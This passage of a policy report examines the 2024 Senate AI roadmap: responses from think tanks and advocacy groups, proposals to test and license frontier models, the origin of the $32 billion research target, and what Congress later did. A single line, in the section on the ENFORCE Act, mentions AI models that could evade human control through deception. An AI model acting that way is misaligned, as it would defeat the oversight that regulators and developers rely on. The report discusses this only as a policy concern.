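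He was right that nobody had direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. But in the AGI passage, the senators asked committees to estimate the risk before making policy, which partly answers his complaint. His objection is stronger against the classification proposal, which could cause real damage to open research if Congress adopted it on weak evidence.

Omaar told Miller and Hendrix that Congress was listening to people who wanted the United States to keep its lead, and was learning from Europe's mistake of regulating too strictly. She said some problems might need new regulation, but guidelines or incentives could deal with many others. She wanted a national plan for adopting AI as well as developing it. She did not mention the AGI passage in her statement, although the passage was close to her own request.

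In AEI's *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), John Bailey welcomed the roadmap's proposed funding for testing infrastructure and the US AI Safety Institute, as well as its lack of pauses or complex licensing systems. He saw these as compatible because better tests would help companies without giving a regulator a veto. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* also approved of the move away from "preemptive regulation", and cited Adam Thierer of R Street on the lack of a broad AI regulator or mandatory licences and audits. Both pieces count the lack of licences as a merit, so their praise doesn't show that the frontier risk provisions were strong.

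Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was pleased for a more specific reason. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that rules on biological risk should depend on particular capabilities, not on proxies such as computing power. Such rules would leave most work on AI and biotechnology alone. She was also encouraged by the attention to export controls, but she wanted Congress to clarify who would be liable for models with certain biological capabilities.

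The groups most worried about catastrophe disagreed about how much credit the senators deserved. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded them for recognising the risks from AGI and called for regulation as soon as possible. Jason Green-Lowe was much harsher a day after the roadmap's release, in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). He complained that after a year of listening, the senators had drafted no legislation and had given the country a roadmap with "no destination". His organisation, which developed and promoted policies against catastrophic AI risk, had already published a model bill that would have created a federal office to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

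The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter from the weeks after the release, summarised the roadmap without judging its risk provisions. In the same issue, the centre argued that AI companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and that binding safety law was necessary. By that standard, asking companies to test their own systems would not be enough.

The Future of Life Institute published the most detailed reply, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), in June. The institute liked the capabilities-based approach but thought it would be difficult to apply, because regulators need to know which models to examine before anyone has measured what those models can do, and no established benchmark could show how hazardous a model was without extensive testing. It considered the amount of computation used in training the best available predictor, but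 a single cut-off would miss efficient models and encourage developers to stay just below it.

Its solution was to require an independent audit and a licence for any model that met at least one of several triggers, such as using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training, having more than 100 billion parameters, or scoring above a set level on a test of capability or risk. The developer would have to prove that the system was safe. Less capable systems would face lighter rules.

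This is a reasonable answer to the measurement problem, and it fits the senators' interest in proxy metrics. Hopkins had praised the senators for avoiding such proxies, but the two positions can be reconciled. Computation can be used to choose which models to test, and the test results can then determine what the developer must do. A parameter count is a poorer trigger, because a large model isn't necessarily dangerous.

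The institute also argued that policy didn't have to wait for a definition of AGI. It said that risk rises gradually with capability and that existing systems were already unpredictable. Congress could therefore regulate the most advanced systems without deciding whether any of them counted as AGI. I think this is its strongest criticism of the roadmap, since a committee could spend years defining AGI and still not know which models needed testing.

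### The "stalling tactic" criticism

Other critics cared more about present harms and enforcement. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. They said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" by diverting momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They argued that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law, and that companies knew this.

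Haven called the document "a warmed-over white paper" of suggestions for Congress to "consider" or "explore". She said the senators had ignored existing evidence about how to protect people from AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT thought they had identified the right risks, but said the real test was whether they would now help deliver protections. The Center for American Progress was milder. In its *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, Patrick Gaspard welcomed the bipartisan agreement and put the most weight on a privacy law.

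These critics had more in common with the catastrophic risk groups than the usual division between present and future harms suggests. Kak and West wanted companies to prove that products were safe before releasing them, as the Future of Life Institute proposed for advanced systems. The two camps disagreed about which products and harms mattered most, but both wanted binding rules that applied before release, which the senators had not offered.

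Schumer responded to the criticism by saying, "We're not kicking the ball down the road," as quoted in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, and described committee work as the next logical step. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he told the Senate that "it's the committees that do the legislating" and that he hoped to pass laws by the end of 2024. He did not expect one bill to cover everything and promised not to hold back the bills that were ready.

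Schumer had said from the start that committees would write the laws, so handing the work to them was no surprise. Some committees were already active, and the Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections the day the roadmap came out. Rumman Chowdhury, who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the four senators were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year anyway.

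But his reply leaves two problems. The senators had justified their group partly by saying that AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, pointed out that they then handed AI back to the committees, and treated spending as urgent but regulation as something that could wait. The Future of Life Institute raised the same concern about jurisdiction for general-purpose systems, which might be used in schools, hospitals and the armed forces at once. It also warned that the November election could disrupt the committees' work.

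The other problem is that Schumer was majority leader, with more control than anyone over which bills reached the Senate floor. He could not write every bill himself, but he could have given committees deadlines or promised floor time to a testing bill. Kak and West did not show that he meant to delay regulation. Their claim about the effect of the forums is more plausible, but it is hard to prove because nobody knows whether the Senate would have acted sooner without the forums.

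### What Congress did next

Schumer had hoped for new laws by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none on frontier risk. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the ENFORCE Act in May, Transformer reported. The bill would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI models that made it much easier to create weapons of mass destruction, or that could evade human control through deception. It had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress had not required pre-deployment evaluation either.

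The AI Safety Institute was in a weak position because the Biden administration had created it without an act of Congress. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which the senators had cited for its prize competitions, would also have established the institute in law, but the bill expired with that Congress. The Center for AI Policy later called reported plans for mass layoffs at the institute an "alarming threat". In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without needing Congress's permission.

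By then the political mood had changed. The R Street Institute described the 2023 debate as "far more fear-based" than the one in mid-2025, when Congress was more concerned with whether to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published principles for a federal AI law. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quoted a commentator who praised them for focusing on "harms rather than speculative risks". It also warned that Congress might never fully enact them. As of December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law that requires pre-deployment evaluation or gives the renamed centre a permanent legal basis.

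## Where did the $32 billion a year come from, and what did think tanks make of it?

The senators took the figure of $32 billion a year from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that Congress created in a 2018 defence law. NSCAI's *Final Report*, issued in March 2021, describes the commission's task as advising the president and Congress on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director before the two founded SCSP.

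### Five doublings

The commission estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020 (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, American Institute of Physics). It wanted Congress to double that sum five times. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* starts at $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and reaches $32 billion in fiscal 2026. A separate line gives the Pentagon $8 billion a year for AI research.

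SCSP (2024) later explained that $32 billion "mirrors" federal spending on biomedical research, and called it a spending goal rather than an end in itself. A doubling rule and a comparison with medicine are reasonable ways to signal ambition, but neither shows how much money AI researchers could use well. The commission's table lists the agencies that would share the $32 billion but not how much each would get, and a footnote describes all the figures as "initial estimates". Some of the money was meant to go through a new National Technology Foundation, which Congress never created.

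Schmidt and his vice-chair, Bob Work, expected objections to the cost. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, quotes their view that this was no time for "fears of deficit spending". They thought even $40 billion a year, for civilian and defence combined, was probably too low. Congress had just passed a much smaller plan, the National AI Initiative Act, with spending goals of a little over $1 billion for three civilian agencies that year.

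### From the commission to the roadmap

Yll Bajraktari brought the $32 billion figure to the second forum, on 24 October 2023. He wrote in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that Congress must appropriate that sum for non-defence AI research, "as recommended by NSCAI", and should start by fully funding the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios reported that Schumer told reporters that day that participants thought the government needed "at a minimum $32 billion". Neither Bajraktari in his written request nor Schumer in the quoted remark specified that this was an annual sum.

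In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible" through the normal budget process. Until then, emergency appropriations, which Congress grants outside that process, would fill the gap. A 2023 law had capped spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, which made ordinary increases unlikely, but emergency money does not count against such caps.

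The senators left the commission's timetable out of their main recommendation but kept it in the appendix: $8 billion for fiscal 2024, $16 billion for 2025, and $32 billion for 2026 and every year after. The first three years add up to $56 billion. Fiscal 2024 began on 1 October 2023, before the second forum met, and was more than half over when the roadmap came out.

Some news reports got the period wrong. The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) described the proposal as at least $32 billion over three years, and SecurityWeek's *Senators Urge $32 Billion in Emergency Spending on AI* reprinted the mistake. That would be less than $11 billion a year, about a third of the real target. The three-year schedule in the appendix may have caused the confusion, and Schumer may have added to it by telling the Senate that the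 group recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding". Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* correctly reported the figure as annual.

### How far away was the target?

The best official totals come from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. They include projects mainly about AI and projects where AI is only one part, such as those in robotics. The fiscal 2026 figure is from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

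| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal AI research spending or request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion spent |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion requested |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion requested |

In fiscal 2023, government spending was not very far below the level the commission had recommended. A year later, the recommended level had doubled and spending had fallen slightly. To meet the senators' goal, Congress would have had to multiply the 2024 total by almost eleven, or by eighteen if only projects mainly about AI counted.

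Even these figures overstate civilian AI funding. NITRD calls them non-defence investments, but its list of agencies includes several parts of the Defense Department. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, found that the 2025 request for projects mainly about AI included $314 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the department, together more than a quarter of the total.

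### The same people twice

Schmidt and Bajraktari led the commission that proposed the $32 billion figure, founded SCSP, the think tank that promoted it, and sat in the forums where senators discussed it. Bajraktari wrote openly in his statement that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission. Senators could still have mistaken SCSP's support for independent evidence that $32 billion was the right amount, when its founders were defending their own earlier recommendation.

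The figure came from a commission that Congress had set up to advise it, not from a private lobbying request. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021), and the commission published its proposal more than two years before the forums. Senators had good reason to consult it. This answers the charge that a think tank inserted its own number into the roadmap, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. The senators could have asked the Congressional Budget Office or a group with no link to the commission to estimate what the agencies needed, but the roadmap cites no such estimate.

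The hosts also knew the commission's work long before Bajraktari testified. Peterson reports that Schumer first discussed the Endless Frontier Act, his proposal to spend $100 billion over five years on technology research, at a conference the commission held in 2019. All four hosts spoke at an SCSP summit in September 2023, and Bajraktari thanked them for leading Senate efforts to act on the commission's strategy. They might well have chosen the same figure even if SCSP had not taken part in the forums.

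### Did everyone at the second forum agree?

In the appendix, the senators wrote that "all of the attendees" at the second forum supported spending at least as much as the commission had recommended. On the day of the forum, Schumer more cautiously described "just about universality", even among some very conservative people.

The written statements show less agreement than either version describes. Bajraktari explicitly asked for the $32 billion. Max Tegmark's recommendations included more money for safety research, a much narrower purpose. Steve Case, the co-founder of AOL, urged Congress in his opening remarks to "appropriate the balance of the $10 billion" from the CHIPS and Science Act. The appendix names 21 guests but links to only 20 statements, with none for the economist Tyler Cowen. This doesn't disprove the claim of unanimity, since guests could have asked for other things in writing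 and still agreed when a senator raised the figure aloud. But the evidence for that claim is the hosts' summary of a closed meeting.

Even if everyone had agreed on a total, they would still have disagreed about how to spend it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who was at that forum, told Miller and Hendrix that the roadmap put huge sums into "extremely narrow technical investigations". He said participant after participant had stressed the need for research on AI's social effects as well. Fortune (2024) reported that Alondra Nelson, another guest, called the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values".

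### What the money was for

The commission had proposed $32 billion for AI research and development. The senators used the same number for "AI innovation", and their list of priorities for the emergency money went well beyond research:

- **Research across government.** The Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, NASA and other agencies would share a joint programme, with prizes for "grand challenges" in science and engineering.
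- **The National AI Research Resource.** This would give researchers and students computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. The senators wanted Congress to establish it by passing the CREATE AI Act.
- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).** It would get money for AI testing, for the AI Safety Institute, which it housed, and for overdue work on its buildings.
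- **Unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act.** Congress had authorised programmes such as regional technology hubs and advanced computing at national laboratories, but authorising a programme doesn't pay for it. That takes a separate appropriation.
- **Government operations.** Export control officials would get better computer systems, election offices would get help with AI and cybersecurity, and federal agencies would modernise their technology.

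The senators gave no dollar amount for any of these items. Building repairs and election grants could count towards the total, so Congress might have reached $32 billion while spending less on AI research than the commission wanted. The senators' list also included chip research, whereas the commission had budgeted for semiconductors separately.

They drew up another list for defence, again without a total. It included more money for DARPA, more computing capacity inside the Pentagon and the data sharing that Allen had sought. It also included tools for evaluating AI models at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats worsened by AI. These items and the AI Safety Institute were the parts of the spending plan most relevant to frontier risk.

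Ambrose reported that Schumer said at the press conference that defence spending would probably be "about as large as the non-defense", which would have brought the total to around $64 billion a year. The commission had asked for only $8 billion for military AI research, so its report doesn't support the larger defence sum.

### Too much money, or money for the wrong people?

Roll Call reported that technology companies welcomed the promise of federal spending. Rounds defended the spending as an investment that would "pay dividends for the taxpayers", and said the returns could include medical cures and weapons good enough to help avoid a war.

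SCSP made the most detailed case for the money in a paper published four months after the roadmap. It argued that private companies would neglect research that took too long to pay off, and that China was increasing its own public spending. It also warned against "blanket increases" and said most of the new funding should go to the five civilian departments and agencies that already spent the most on AI research, including the Energy Department and NSF, to pay for basic research and shared facilities. This argument is better than the biomedical comparison because SCSP identified what the market is likely to underfund. It supports a large increase but doesn't show why the figure should be $32 billion.

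Omaar welcomed the investment but thought it leaned too heavily on research, so she wanted a national plan for adoption. She thought better AI would not help hospitals or schools that never used it. Allen had made a similar point about the Pentagon.

The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that the money would strengthen the companies that already dominated AI. Kak and West of AI Now said it risked "further consolidating power back in AI infrastructure providers". Public grants for computing can easily end up as payments to a few cloud and chip companies. In *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, Open Markets' director, Barry Lynn, complained that the senators had offered no guarantee against this. He told the rest of Congress to ignore most of their recommendations. Haven objected to "massive public investment to support the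 priorities of the tech industry".

Bajraktari had predicted nearly the opposite, that the National AI Research Resource would stop expertise from becoming concentrated in a handful of companies. Both outcomes are possible. A university team with public computing time can do work that only a large company could otherwise afford, even if the government rents that time from a large company. Much depends on who owns the machines and on what terms, and the senators set no conditions on either. Lynn was right about the missing guarantee, which is a reason to attach conditions to the money rather than refuse it.

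Neither organisation opposed public investment in principle. Lynn thought "smart public investment" could create alternatives to the big companies. Both organisations helped to write Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a reply to the roadmap. It called for an industrial policy that would spend taxpayers' money in the public interest and limit the industry's concentration of power.

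Objections to the cost itself were rarer. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, made one a few weeks after the release. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, Londoño (2024) called most of the list a poor use of taxpayers' money and criticised the senators for continuing with industrial policy despite its "repeated failures". He made an exception for better government data and software, which might save money later. He preferred to let companies deduct all their research spending from their taxable income in the year they spent it. Such tax relief encourages research that companies expect to profit from, so it would do little for the long-term work that SCSP wanted to fund. Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, also a free-market organisation, did not object to the price in his response.

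### What Congress did with the request

Congress passed no emergency AI package before Schumer lost the majority in January 2025. It then funded most agencies for the rest of fiscal 2025 with a stopgap law that largely kept spending at the previous year's levels. Federal Budget IQ had expected civilian agencies to end the year with less than President Biden had requested.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research, less than Congress had provided for 2024 if the two totals count the same things. Final AI appropriations for 2025 and 2026 are harder to establish because Congress funds agencies and has no single account for AI research. SCSP complained that even the published figures were neither timely nor standardised. Even if Congress had granted the 2025 and 2026 requests in full, funding would have reached about a fifth of the commission's level for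 2025 and less than a tenth for 2026.

NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Republican senators had put billions towards AI initiatives in President Trump's large domestic policy law of 2025. Republicans passed that law without Democratic votes, whereas the four senators had proposed a bipartisan emergency package.

The CREATE AI Act has done better than the spending target, but it doesn't appear to have become law. In the Congress that ended in January 2025, it got no further than the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new House version in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists that vote as the bill's latest action. Young introduced a Senate version, *Creating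 Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), in April 2026, with Heinrich and Rounds among his co-sponsors.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists supporters of the House bill, including SeedAI, a nonprofit whose founder, Austin Carson, attended the second forum. NSF has run the research resource as a pilot for about two years, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill would make the resource permanent, but its sponsors will have to start again unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.
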